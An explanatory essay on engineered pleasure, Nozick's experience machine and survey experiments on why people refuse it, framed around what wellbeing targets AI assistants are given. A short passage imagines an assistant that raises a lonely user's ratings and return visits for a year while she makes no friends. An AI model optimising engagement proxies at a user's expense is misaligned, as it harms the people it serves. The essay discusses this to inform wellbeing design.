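# Engineered pleasure and human wellbeing targets: what surveys, experiments and brain stimulation show

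## Pleasure, wellbeing and the experience machine

Engineered pleasure is good feeling produced by acting directly on a person's experience or brain rather than by improving their life. Philosophers took an interest in it because it tests theories of what makes a life go well. In the best-known test, *The Experience Machine* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a device that could give people any experience they wanted and asked whether they would plug in for life. Most survey participants who have since been asked this question decline. Doctors have also placed electrodes in the reward circuits of some patients' brains, which provides evidence about real engineered pleasure. Companies that build AI assistants have a practical reason to care about both kinds of evidence, since trying to improve people's lives requires some idea of what makes a life better.

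### Four forms of engineered pleasure

A simulated life is the most thorough form of engineered pleasure. The person experiences writing a novel or making a friend and believes it is real, though none of it happens.

In 2018, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven offered survey participants an imaginary mood pill, which does much less than the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the pill changes how a person feels, perhaps as amphetamines or cocaine do, but not how they see the world. Someone who takes it still has their real family and job. If anything goes wrong, it is that their feelings no longer suit their circumstances.

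A year before Nozick's book, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, considered pleasure produced directly by electrodes, without simulated experiences. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, who had inserted electrodes into the brains of rats. With the electrode in certain regions, a rat would learn to press a lever that switched on the current. It would neglect food to get to the lever, and some rats pressed every few seconds for hours. Smart took this as a sign of pleasure and pictured a man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. To remove the obvious objections, he supposed that the man does a full day's work, comes home to a few contented hours at the switch and suffers no after-effects, in a society that has already dealt with hunger and disease.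 Smart concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call this the world we have been striving for. His own first reaction was "Surely not", though he could not say that evolution had made human beings for anything higher.

The fourth form is a product that its designers tune to feel good, such as a video feed or a chatty assistant. It is a borderline case because it reaches the brain through the ordinary senses and may also do its users some good. It counts as engineered pleasure to the extent that its makers aim at the good feeling itself. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a Google DeepMind study, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out that commercial incentives can favour products that people like and use over those that serve their long-term wellbeing.

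Only the simulated life depends on false belief, because a person can take the pill or work the switch knowing exactly what it does. An objection to being deceived therefore applies to Nozick's machine but not to Smart's electrodes, and anyone who dislikes both must have a further reason.

### What "good for a person" means

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *Well-Being*, Roger Crisp's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ties the idea to the phrase "good for". For example, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting, though contemplating it may be good for us.

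Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, distinguishes moral goodness from wellbeing with the story of Korva, a student who loves meat but can buy only the factory-farmed kind. Heathwood stipulates that there are strong moral reasons not to buy it. In one future, Korva keeps eating meat, seldom thinks about the matter and feels good about herself. In the other, she gives up meat, enjoys her meals less, grows apart from friends and family who tease her about it, and becomes less healthy because she does not know how to eat well without it. The second life is morally better but worse for Korva. Answers about the experience machine can also reflect moral concerns rather than wellbeing. If a father refuses to plug in because his children need him, we learn about his duties but perhaps nothing about his wellbeing.

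The word "happiness" has two senses. In one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) sets out, a happy life is one that goes well for the person, so happiness is another name for wellbeing. In the other, happiness is a state of mind, and how much that state is worth remains an open question. Philosophers also disagree about which state it is. Some say it is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, some a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole, and some a sound emotional condition. A deeply distressed woman who keeps herself constantly busy, for example, may have mostly pleasant hours, broken by occasional fits of tears, and so count as happy on the first of these views but not on the last. Below, "happiness" means the state of mind.

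Smart had the same problem with the electrode operator. The man is certainly contented and enjoying himself, yet many of us hesitate to call him happy. Smart's explanation was that calling someone happy partly expresses approval, and that we do not now want to become electrode operators, even if we know we would be perfectly satisfied once we had.

Theories of wellbeing also depend on a distinction between what is good for someone in itself and what is good for them because of what it brings. Heathwood separates the two by imagining a person getting the thing without its usual effects. Someone who wins the lottery and immediately loses all of it in a bad investment has gained nothing, so the win was good only for what the money could buy. Hedonists and their critics agree that friendship is good for people, but they disagree about whether it would still be good without any of the pleasure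 it gives, and whether its pleasures would be worth as much without the friend.

### Four kinds of theory and one deceived businessman

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) introduced the usual classification of theories of wellbeing into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. A case by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows where they differ. A successful businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. A second businessman's life feels exactly the same to him, but everyone around him is deceiving him for personal gain, and he never finds out.

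Hedonism, as Heathwood states it, is the view that every episode of pleasure is good in itself for whoever has it, every episode of pain is bad in itself for whoever has it, and nothing else is good or bad in itself for anyone. The value of each episode depends on its intensity and duration, and the value of a life for the person living it is the sum of these values, with pains counted as negative. The two businessmen have the same sum, so hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them.

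Many people find that verdict absurd, but hedonism deserves to be taken seriously. Crisp explains its appeal by asking how anything could benefit a person except in so far as they enjoy it. Hedonism does not recommend a life of drink and debauchery. Hedonists have long argued that the pleasures of the mind last longer and cost less, and a hedonist about wellbeing can care as much as anyone about other people's pleasure and pain. Weijers (2017) argues in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* that faults in the structure of Kagan's case make it an unreliable source of evidence about wellbeing.

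Hedonism belongs to a wider family, the mental-state theories, on which only how life feels from the inside matters to wellbeing. A member of the family need not single out pleasure. One version holds that people do well when they believe they are getting what they want; another might hold that they do well when they judge their lives satisfactory. The deceived businessman believes the one and judges the other, so he loses nothing on either. (Where life satisfaction belongs is a matter of dispute. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, contains an argument that theories built on it are really a type of desire theory.)

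According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. The second businessman wants his wife to love him, and she does not, so he is worse off than the first, however he feels. But a man who wanted only to feel loved would be no worse off for being deceived, and a person who wanted to spend life in Nozick's tank would do well there.

Desire theories also have difficulty with engineered states, which Crisp illustrates with an example from Parfit. A free and plentiful drug causes a very strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it gives no pleasure, but going without it causes severe suffering. If each satisfied desire adds to wellbeing, becoming an addict would benefit you every day, which seems wrong. Many desire theorists reply that desires about one's life as a whole take priority, and most of us have a standing desire not to be addicts.

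Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. The list usually includes pleasure, along with goods such as knowledge and friendship. The deceived businessman has pleasure but lacks real friends and a true picture of his own life. On this view, he is worse off than someone with all three, but better off than someone with none. Critics ask who decides what belongs on the list, and how a friend benefits someone who neither wants nor enjoys having one. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if that person also enjoys or wants them.

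### Nozick's two versions

Nozick described the experience machine twice. In the 1974 version, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library drawn from other people's lives. After two years you come out for ten minutes or ten hours, choose the next two years and go back in. The 1989 version, from *The Examined Life*, has no scheduled breaks. You can programme a day, a week or a year, but Nozick asks whether you would enter for the rest of your life.

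Nozick was already asking about plugging in "for life" in 1974, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy overstates the change when it describes the first offer as two years and the second as lifelong. But the 1974 version included a break every two years, when the person would learn that none of it had happened, and some survey participants gave the misery of those moments as their reason for refusing. They were weighing pleasure against pain, as a hedonist would, while Nozick wanted to know whether anything besides experience matters. The 1989 wording avoids this problem by removing the breaks.

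Both versions come with conditions that the reader has to accept:

- The machine works. Nozick wrote that it would give you any experience you desired, and in 1989 added that its makers are friendly and trustworthy. Crisp's retelling is blunter: there is no worry about its breaking down.
- You do not know that you are inside. In 1974 you think that everything is really happening; in 1989 Nozick spelled out that you will not remember having entered.
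- Nobody needs you outside. Other people can plug in too, so you have no call to stay out for their sake.
- A few moments of distress before you plug in should not put you off, given what comes after.

In 1989 Nozick narrowed the question further, to whether any life could be better than one on the machine. None could be if all that mattered was how a life feels to the person living it. He set aside whether the technology is possible, whether you might already be in such a machine, and whether the experiences inside amount to a real world of their own. He also set aside whether the machine is better than a life of torture, which it might be.

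In 1974, Nozick gave three reasons not to plug into the experience machine. We want to do things, not just experience doing them; we want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not; and the machine confines us to a human-made reality. He then imagined two more machines to meet these objections. A "transformation machine" could first turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, and a "result machine" could bring about in the world any result you would have produced. Neither satisfied Nozick, who suspected that people want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

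The later text is less critical of pleasure than its reputation suggests. Nozick objected to spending a whole life on the machine, but he called happiness precious and allowed that some time on the machine might teach you something, or give pleasures that would be "quite acceptable in limited doses".

### Wellbeing targets and hedonic proxies

A wellbeing target is the definition of human wellbeing that developers train or instruct an AI system to pursue. A hedonic proxy is a measure of good feeling, approval or repeated use that stands in for wellbeing when wellbeing can't be measured directly.

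A woman might move to a new city for work and tell her AI assistant that she is lonely. If the developers have set a sensible target, the assistant should aim to make her life go better, which presumably includes having some friends nearby. It cannot observe that directly, but it can observe how she rates each conversation and whether she comes back the next evening. An assistant that is warm, funny and always available could raise both measures for a year while she meets no one.

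As Gabriel and colleagues note, no instrument measures pleasure directly, let alone wellbeing, so researchers have to rely on proxies such as self-reports. Proxies that are easy to collect often do not closely track what they stand for. Even health can be a weaker proxy than expected. Researchers expected current illness to strongly predict wellbeing late in life, but in a 2017 study that Gabriel and colleagues cite, it accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported wellbeing.

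A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could both call the lonely woman's ratings a poor proxy for her wellbeing, but for different reasons. The hedonist would object that ratings and return visits may not track how good her days feel, a problem that a perfect pleasure meter would fix. The list theorist would object that even a perfect meter would not measure whether she has friends. The choice between theories therefore matters in practice, especially when a system becomes good at producing the feeling without the friends.

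Evidence on whether people refuse or crave engineered pleasure bears on what a wellbeing target should contain, but it is mixed. People who turn down the experience machine seem to want something besides good feeling, while the rats that pressed a lever for brain stimulation seemed to want nothing else.

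## Status quo bias and misreading in answers about the machine

Most people who hear Nozick's question turn the machine down. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the 1974 version to 79 first-year university students, and 66 (84%) refused. Professional philosophers answer similarly. When PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, asked them in 2020 whether they would enter, about 77% of the 1,642 answers were no, 13% yes and 10% something else (*Survey Results*).

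Nozick thought people refuse the machine because they want to live in contact with reality. There are at least two other explanations. Some people may be unwilling to give up the life they have, whatever it consists of. Others may be refusing a machine that breaks down or leaves their children without a parent, which is not the machine Nozick described. Since 2010, several philosophers have run experiments to measure how much of the refusal these explanations account for. The more they account for, the weaker the refusals are as evidence against hedonism.

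### Keeping what one has

Status quo bias is an unreasoned preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which students filled in a survey and received either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random. They could then swap it for the other for free. About half of them should have received the item they liked less, but only about 10% swapped.

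A field study of electricity customers found something similar. One group had a reliable, expensive service and the other a cheaper service with more power cuts. The researchers offered everyone six combinations of price and reliability and marked one as the customer's current service. In both groups about 60% preferred the option marked as their own, and only 6% wanted what the other group had. Weijers accepts that both results might have other explanations, but the bias is fairly well established. Piara, Lam and Feldman repeated four decision problems from the 1988 study that first demonstrated it. They ran two experiments, each with over 300 American participants, and found strong support for the bias in three of the problems.

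On the usual account, people weigh a possible loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Accepting Nozick's offer involves a very large loss, since you give up your whole present life for one you know only by description.

Some attachments to the familiar are reasonable, however. A parent may keep a child's first shoes, which nobody would buy, because seeing them brings back happy memories. Weijers counts that as a good reason. The preference becomes irrational only if the parent would keep the shoes over something that would bring more joy, all else equal. So evidence that people cling to their present lives shows bias only if they lack a good reason to do so.

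### Asking people who are already inside

In *Mental Statism and the Experience Machine* (1994), Adam Kolber reversed Nozick's question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked whether you would get off an experience machine if you were already connected to it. People who value reality for its own sake should want to leave, while those who mainly want to keep what they have should want to stay.

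Weijers wrote his own reversed case, the Trip to Reality. You are at a conference when someone tells you that you have been living in an experience machine and offers you a blue pill to leave it. You take the pill out of curiosity. Reality is much like the world you know, only a little duller, but nearly all your friends and family are in machines themselves or never existed. You find your father, and after a few conversations you realise he is not really the man you know as Dad. A red pill would return you to your old life with no memory of the trip. Weijers says, based on his impression from presenting both cases, that dramatically more people choose the machine in this one than in Nozick's.

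Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student at the University of North Carolina, collected data for *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, which Ross quotes in *A Response to The Experience Machine* (2022), a stranger called Mr Smith comes to your door. He apologises and explains that your brain was put in an experience machine by mistake, in place of someone else's. Everything you have experienced so far has come from a computer program designed to please you. You can stay connected, in which case he will erase your memory of the conversation, or you can go back to your real life.

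De Brigard told some students nothing about that real life, others that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and others that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about it, 13% when it was the prison and 50% when it was Monaco. Each group had only 24 students, so these percentages represent 13, 3 and 12 people.

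Writers who cite the experiment often report only the 13%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, contrasts it with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine but does not mention the prison. The omission matters because someone can value reality highly and still not want to spend life in a cell. The prison version does keep the trade Nozick had in mind, with more pleasure inside the machine than outside. But his readers were comparing the machine with an ordinary life, and he had expressly set aside the question of whether it would be better than a life of torture.

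The version with no details is a fairer comparison. We would expect about 16% to choose reality if only the status quo mattered, the same share that gave up their present life in Weijers's study, and about 84% if the status quo made no difference. The actual figure, 54%, lies between these, which suggests that some people were attached to the life they knew and others really did want reality. We can't conclude much more, because Weijers and De Brigard tested different students with different stories, and the 54% comes from only 24 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

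De Brigard's best evidence comes from the Monaco scenario. A rich artist's life there would seem to offer both reality and plenty of pleasure, so a person who cares only about those two things should choose it, but half the students did not. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have been experiencing, whether or not it is virtual. In a second experiment, he told students that their life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59% chose to stay, compared with 46% of those told nothing about it in the first experiment. The change is in the direction he expected, but in a group of 24 it would amount to three people.

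Reversal also has a weakness as a method because, as Rowland pointed out, De Brigard's version only shifts the status quo from reality to the machine. If status quo bias makes Nozick's readers less willing to plug in, it also makes De Brigard's less willing to unplug. Comparing the two sets of answers may show that the bias exists, but neither set shows what people would choose without it.

### Choosing for a stranger

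Weijers tried to write a version in which neither answer had this advantage. On 15 August 2012 he handed out anonymous surveys in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student responded to only one of seven scenarios. The marketing and philosophy students' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario.

He changed Nozick's scenario in three steps. First, he kept the offer addressed to the reader but rewrote it to remove distractions, explaining, for instance, that life in the machine would still feel like making your own decisions and would include occasional grief and struggle. He then gave the offer to a stranger called Boris and asked whether Boris should accept, on the theory that we judge more rationally when the life at stake is not our own. In the last step, Boris had already spent half his life in an experience machine and had most of his enjoyable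 experiences there, so neither life was simply the one he was used to.

The table shows how many students favoured the machine in 2012 and in a 2011 run that Weijers carried out with philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington.

| Version | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 wording | – | 13 of 79 (16%) |
| A stranger | 45 of 93 (48%) | 43 of 82 (52%) |
| A stranger who has spent half his life inside | 75 of 124 (60%) | 42 of 77 (55%) |

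In a 2012 study, support for the machine rose from 16% to 55% as the scenario changed, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the 55% figure as evidence of status quo bias. But 52% already favoured the machine when the choice was for an ordinary stranger. Splitting Boris's life in half, the only change aimed purely at status quo bias, added about two percentage points.

This last step was not statistically significant, according to Weijers's notes. His one-tailed Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.457, which means that if the change of wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction nearly half the time. The p-values for the other two steps were below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.008 for the rewriting and 0.015 for the move from oneself to a stranger.

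The 2011 run seems to give more support to status quo bias. Splitting Boris's life raised support by 12 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Weijers's 2018 conference slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, give p = 0.025 for a 12-point gap, but the counts in the article fit 0.051. The wording also differed slightly between the runs. In 2011 people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while in 2012 they only felt as if they did.

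If we ignore that difference and combine the two runs, 58% favoured the machine for the half-and-half stranger and 50% for the ordinary one. The margin of error on the gap runs from just below zero to about 18 points. Status quo bias may therefore have a moderate effect on answers about a stranger, but these experiments don't establish one. The 38-point rise from Nozick's wording to the final version does not measure that effect.

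Some of the bias may have disappeared earlier, when Weijers stopped asking students about themselves and asked about Boris instead. Boris's present life isn't theirs, so they have less reason to feel its loss. But a student who would think of her own mother when deciding for herself may not think of Boris's, and people may be more willing to take risks with a stranger's life than with their own. Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that some participants refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Those answers seem inconsistent if the question is only what makes a life go better, but the inconsistency doesn't show which answer to correct.

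The half-and-half version also tells readers that Boris enjoyed himself most inside the machine, which is a reason for him to go back whatever the status quo is. He knows what he would be getting, while Nozick's reader doesn't and may refuse because the new life is a gamble. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, names both risk aversion and status quo bias as possible influences on these choices. The two are easy to confuse because the status quo is usually also the safer option.

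Weijers concludes that his final version provides no strong evidence for or against mental-state theories. That seems right, because 42 of 77 is close to an even split.

### Smith's objections

The philosopher Basil Smith replied to De Brigard in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011). He objected, among other things, that the groups were too small and that De Brigard had said too little about how he ran the experiment. Both objections are fair, but Weijers's study largely avoids them because it had about 80 students for each of the versions in the table and described its procedure in full.

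Smith also doubted that students could represent people in general. Sources disagree about what kind of students De Brigard used. The Chronicle describes undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them philosophy students. In response to Smith, the encyclopedia points out that the experimenters wanted to test whether philosophers could rely on the usual reaction to Nozick's case, not to find out what humanity thinks. For that, it may be enough to show that the reaction changes when irrelevant details do. Weijers found a better reply in Smith's own data. Smith gave a reversed scenario to a mixed group of people in two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine. The closest figure from De Brigard's students is 59%, and Weijers thinks Smith's heavier emphasis on starting a new life could explain most of the difference.

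A more general objection was that people answering a survey are not really facing the choice. Someone with the electrodes ready might feel dread or temptation that someone filling in a questionnaire does not. Smith concluded that experiments of this kind could never work. According to the encyclopedia, calm may be an advantage, because strong feeling tends to distort judgment and the aim is to learn what is valuable. This is a reasonable defence of the surveys as evidence about value, but they remain poor evidence of how many people would plug in if someone built the machine.

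Smith's most damaging objection is that De Brigard's students could return to reality only by leaving behind everyone they knew. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) describes two reversed scenarios that Smith wrote to test how much this mattered. In one, you go back to reality and have to make new friends and get used to a new place. In the other, you go back to exact recreations of your surroundings and the people you know. Smith's results suggested that De Brigard's story had made status quo bias look larger than it was. Someone who stays to keep a family and a home has a reason for staying other than a preference for the status quo.

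This would explain the Monaco result rather well, since the millionaire's life doesn't include your family and friends. Weijers at first replied that De Brigard's results would still show a noticeable bias after allowing for lost relationships. By 2019 he thought that attachment to people and places could account for both De Brigard's findings and his own, and he left open whether to call it a bias. In De Brigard's story, however, a computer program generated everyone you know, so the students who stayed for the sake of those people were choosing simulated relationships, though their choice may have been reasonable.

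### Refusing a different machine

Imaginative resistance is a failure to accept what a thought experiment stipulates. De Brigard often saw this among his students. Many doubted that a program could predict everything they wanted, or thought they would be unhappy in the machine without their friends. One saw a paradox, because a person who enjoys surprises would spoil them by choosing every experience in advance. Nozick had already addressed most of these objections. People in the machine don't know they are in it, so they can't be disappointed that they chose what happens, and the 1989 version has a random setting for people who like uncertainty.

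Philosophers resist the stipulations too. In 2016 Ben Bramble argued that the machine could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence's language, facial expressions and gestures were too primitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this was true of the technology at the time but irrelevant to a machine that, by stipulation, gives you the full experience of loving someone and being loved in return.

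According to Weijers, telling people to accept the stipulations may not be enough, because intuitive judgments come from a fast, unconscious comparison of the case with the person's past experiences. Nobody has experience of a machine that never fails, so a reader's gut feeling about Nozick's machine may draw on experience of machines that do fail. The reader notices only the unease and has to guess where it came from.

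To see how common such failures were, Weijers asked students to justify their answers and sorted their reasons. Of those who refused Nozick's 1974 machine, 34% showed imaginative resistance. Another 10% showed what he called overactive imagination, adding features Nozick never intended. About 9% said coming out every two years would be depressing, and 12% gave no informative reason.

Some of these classifications are open to dispute. Weijers counted students who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having overactive imaginations, but the encyclopedia objects that the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out. Worries about identity are also hard to classify. Bramble suggested that a machine able to wipe out your memory of plugging in might replace you with someone else, so entering would be a way of dying. The encyclopedia treats this as imaginative resistance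 because Nozick's story implies that you survive. But Nozick never says so outright, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide", so a reader who takes that literally has not obviously misread him.

Responsibilities raise a similar problem. One of Weijers's students wrote "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in Löhr's study could not ignore a husband and son. Nozick's condition that nobody outside needs you should have ruled out such answers, but it is doubtful that parents can set aside the thought that their children need them for a thought experiment.

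Even if we accept all of Weijers's classifications, removing the 34% would leave about 44 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 77% of the remaining students would still refuse. If we also remove the answers classed as overactive imagination, the complaints about two-year breaks and the uninformative answers, about 23 refusals remain, or 64% of the students left. This is a harsh test because it discards doubtful refusals but keeps every acceptance, although some students who accepted may also have misread the case. The misreading that people reveal in their stated reasons therefore cannot explain why most of them refuse.

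Misreading could still influence answers more than people's stated reasons reveal. A student might refuse because she half-expects the machine to break, then write that she prefers reality because that sounds like a better reason. No method of sorting written answers would detect this, and Weijers accepts that people may make up their justifications in this way.

### Whether philosophers do better

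Philosophers sometimes argue that their reactions to thought experiments deserve more trust than students' because they have practice in ignoring irrelevant details. Löhr tested this "expertise defence" by giving several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople showed some imaginative failure. The philosophers' answers were also inconsistent across versions, though slightly less so than the laypeople's. Philosophers may also be biased towards refusing the machine, because textbooks have long taught that one should.

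The 77% in the PhilPapers survey is therefore not a cleaner measure than the students' 84%. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, say that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter. They chose "would you enter?" because Nozick had, and left respondents to fill in the details. A philosopher who answered no might have been thinking of the 1974 machine or the 1989 one, and of her own good or her children's. Even if we discarded 46% of the refusals, assuming Löhr's figure applies here, there would still be about three refusals for every acceptance.

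In slides from 2018, Weijers reports trying to prevent these misunderstandings without giving the choice to a stranger. He recruited 140 American adults online, all with at least a high-school education, and checked that they were paying attention. They read that they had already tried an experience machine, that life inside was far more enjoyable and free of ordinary health problems, and that it included enhanced versions of their favourite people. He told them to assume that the machine always worked and to ignore any effect on family, friends and society. He then asked what would be the best thing for them to do for themselves.

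Under those instructions, 42% said they should accept, far more than the 16% of students who accepted Nozick's original offer, even though the participants were still giving up their own real lives. Clearer wording probably explains some of the increase. But these participants were American adults rather than university students, and they were asked what would be best, which can differ from what they would do.

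Weijers also tested many traits for a link with accepting the machine. People more interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept, and the odds of refusing fell by about a third with each step up a seven-point scale of interest. People who had felt depressed more often in the past week were also more likely to accept, as one would expect if they had less to lose. Weijers had not yet corrected for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance.

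Weijers told one group that the machine worked and that nobody else's interests counted, and 58% still refused to plug in. When he told another group that their family and friends had all plugged into their own machines, only 32% refused. Many people who turn the machine down may therefore care less about reality itself than about the people they share it with.

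## Reality, relationships and ability: what people who refuse want to keep

Someone who accepts Nozick's offer loses contact with the real world, the company of real people, and the chance to do anything outside the tank, all at once. We can't tell from a refusal alone which of these losses people minded. Some researchers have tried to find out by changing one loss and keeping the others the same, with mixed success.

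### Two lives that feel the same

Nozick's machine offers more pleasure but less contact with reality. People's answers depend on how they value both, so the importance of reality alone is hard to isolate. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Roger Crisp compared two lives with equal pleasure in 2006, as Buscicchi (2021) recounts in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*. One person writes a great novel, makes important scientific discoveries and shows courage, wit and love. The other has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people living them. Although Crisp is a prominent defender of hedonism, he expected most of us to recoil from that claim.

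Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, bases an argument on a similar pair. Adam has a good life of the kind available in Western countries. Bill's life feels identical, but he spends all of it in a machine. His mother, the only person who knew about the pregnancy, died in childbirth, and a robot plugged him in straight away. Nobody knows that he exists, so nobody misses him or needs him. If Adam's life is better for Adam than Bill's is for Bill, then hedonism is false, because it implies that the two lives are equally good for them. Neither man moves from one kind of life to the other, so status quo bias can't affect the comparison. Lin concludes that the comparison gives some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively rule it out.

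Readers may still prefer Adam's life for its moral value rather than for how good it is for him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer objected that a life like Adam's contributes something to the world while one like Bill's does not.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested how widely people share the judgment. Rowland started from Weijers's story about Boris, the stranger who has spent half his life in a machine, and removed the difference in pleasure. In this version, half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine and half from reality. The two lives open to him would be equally long and happy, and he knew this. The instructions told participants to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and asked what would be best for Boris himself. Rowland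 recruited 81 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and 73 of them (90%) said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

However, Rowland offered only two boxes, and a convinced hedonist would have wanted a third saying that the choice makes no difference. In the encyclopedia's article on the experience machine, Buscicchi argues that this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland had anticipated the objection and answered it using the participants' written explanations. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself. Rowland adds that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often, which would not produce a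 split of 73 to 8.

The explanations are fairly good evidence that few participants wanted a third option. The argument that indifferent participants would tick the two boxes equally often is weaker, because people with no preference between the two lives may not choose at random. They might tick reality because it is the usual way to live, or just in case it matters.

### The freebie problem

The thought that reality is worth choosing just in case it matters leads to a more serious objection. Weijers set it out in *The freebie problem* (2018) and applied it to Lin's argument in a talk with Georgia Nicholls. *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) uses "freebie" to mean a good that one of two otherwise identical options includes without giving anything up for it. In its example, Adam's and Bill's lives both score 7 out of 10 for experiences,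 but Adam's scores 9 for reality and Bill's scores 1, so Adam's extra reality is the freebie.

Someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should still choose the real life. If hedonism is true, the two lives are equally good and this person loses nothing by choosing the real one, which may well be better if hedonism is false. Only someone certain of hedonism could be indifferent, and no theory of wellbeing is secure enough to justify certainty.

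Buscicchi, whose doctorate Weijers supervised, uses a house to illustrate the problem. If a friend asks whether you would rather have a house and health insurance or just the house, you will probably take both. Your answer shows that you think the insurance might be worth something, but not how much. To find out how much, your friend would have to ask whether you would accept a smaller house to get the insurance.

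The same method would count against rival theories. Weijers and Nicholls imagine two lives in which people satisfy their desires equally, but only one life is very happy throughout. Even a committed desire theorist should choose the happy life, since happiness might matter in its own right. If that choice refuted desire theories, we could refute any theory that names a single good by adding some other plausible good to one of two otherwise equal lives.

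This objection is strong against Rowland's experiment, in which he asked what Boris should do. It less clearly works against Lin, who asked which life is better. Someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should pick Adam's life to be safe, but should still say that the two lives are probably equally good. Weijers and Nicholls treat choosing a life and judging it better as equivalent in most cases. That may be true of quick reactions, but the questions are different. Most of Rowland's participants also didn't write as if they were hedging, although Weijers has warned elsewhere that people may make up their justifications.

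The 90% figure is some evidence that people value reality for its own sake, but it doesn't measure how much they value it. The figure would be the same whether nine in ten people cared enormously about reality or only slightly.

### How much weight reality carries

Weijers and Nicholls recommend returning to comparisons in which people must give up some of one good to get more of another. Weijers's half-and-half story about Boris is one, because the machine life in it is far more enjoyable. In that case, 55% of his students chose the machine. Rowland argues that those students need not be hedonists, even though their choice seems to support hedonism. They may hold what Rowland calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, the view that reality is good for us in itself but that pleasure is better, so a life of great pleasure in a machine is better than a real life with far less of it.

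A numerical example shows how this view could produce both results. Let the value of a life be

V = P + w × R

where P is the pleasure in the life on a scale from 0 to 10, R is 1 for a real life and 0 for a life in the machine, and w is the weight a person gives to reality, measured in points of pleasure. In Rowland's version, we can give both lives 5 points of pleasure. In Weijers's version, we can give the real life 5 and the machine life 8. The scale and the weights are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

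| Weight given to reality | Share of people | Equal pleasure: real life against machine | Unequal pleasure: real life against machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 against 5, a tie | 5 against 8, machine |
| 1 | 45% | 6 against 5, reality | 6 against 8, machine |
| 5 | 45% | 10 against 5, reality | 10 against 8, reality |

With equal pleasure, anyone who gives reality any weight chooses the real life, which makes 90%. With unequal pleasure, reality has to be worth more than the 3 points of pleasure that Boris would give up. The first two groups choose the machine, which makes 55%. (The table assumes that people who see a tie tick the machine. If they tossed a coin instead, 20% would have to give reality no weight and 35% a weight of 1.)

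A population in which only one person in ten is a strict hedonist could therefore have given both sets of answers. But the example does not show that hedonists are that rare. The middle group would answer the same way if its members gave reality a weight of only 0.01, or if they were hedonists with doubts. Someone who is 95% sure that reality is worth nothing, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it is worth 20 points, should give it an expected weight of 1. In this example, the 90% and the 55% are only the shares of people with weights above 0 and above 3.

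The two figures also come from different samples, as Rowland surveyed 81 online workers and Weijers surveyed 77 first-year students. The machines differed in more than pleasure, since Weijers's was an "unpredictable roller-coaster ride" and Rowland's was extraordinarily safe. Anyone who wanted to build such weights into a wellbeing target would need to estimate them properly, by giving the same people a series of choices with a larger pleasure gap each time and recording where they switch to the machine.

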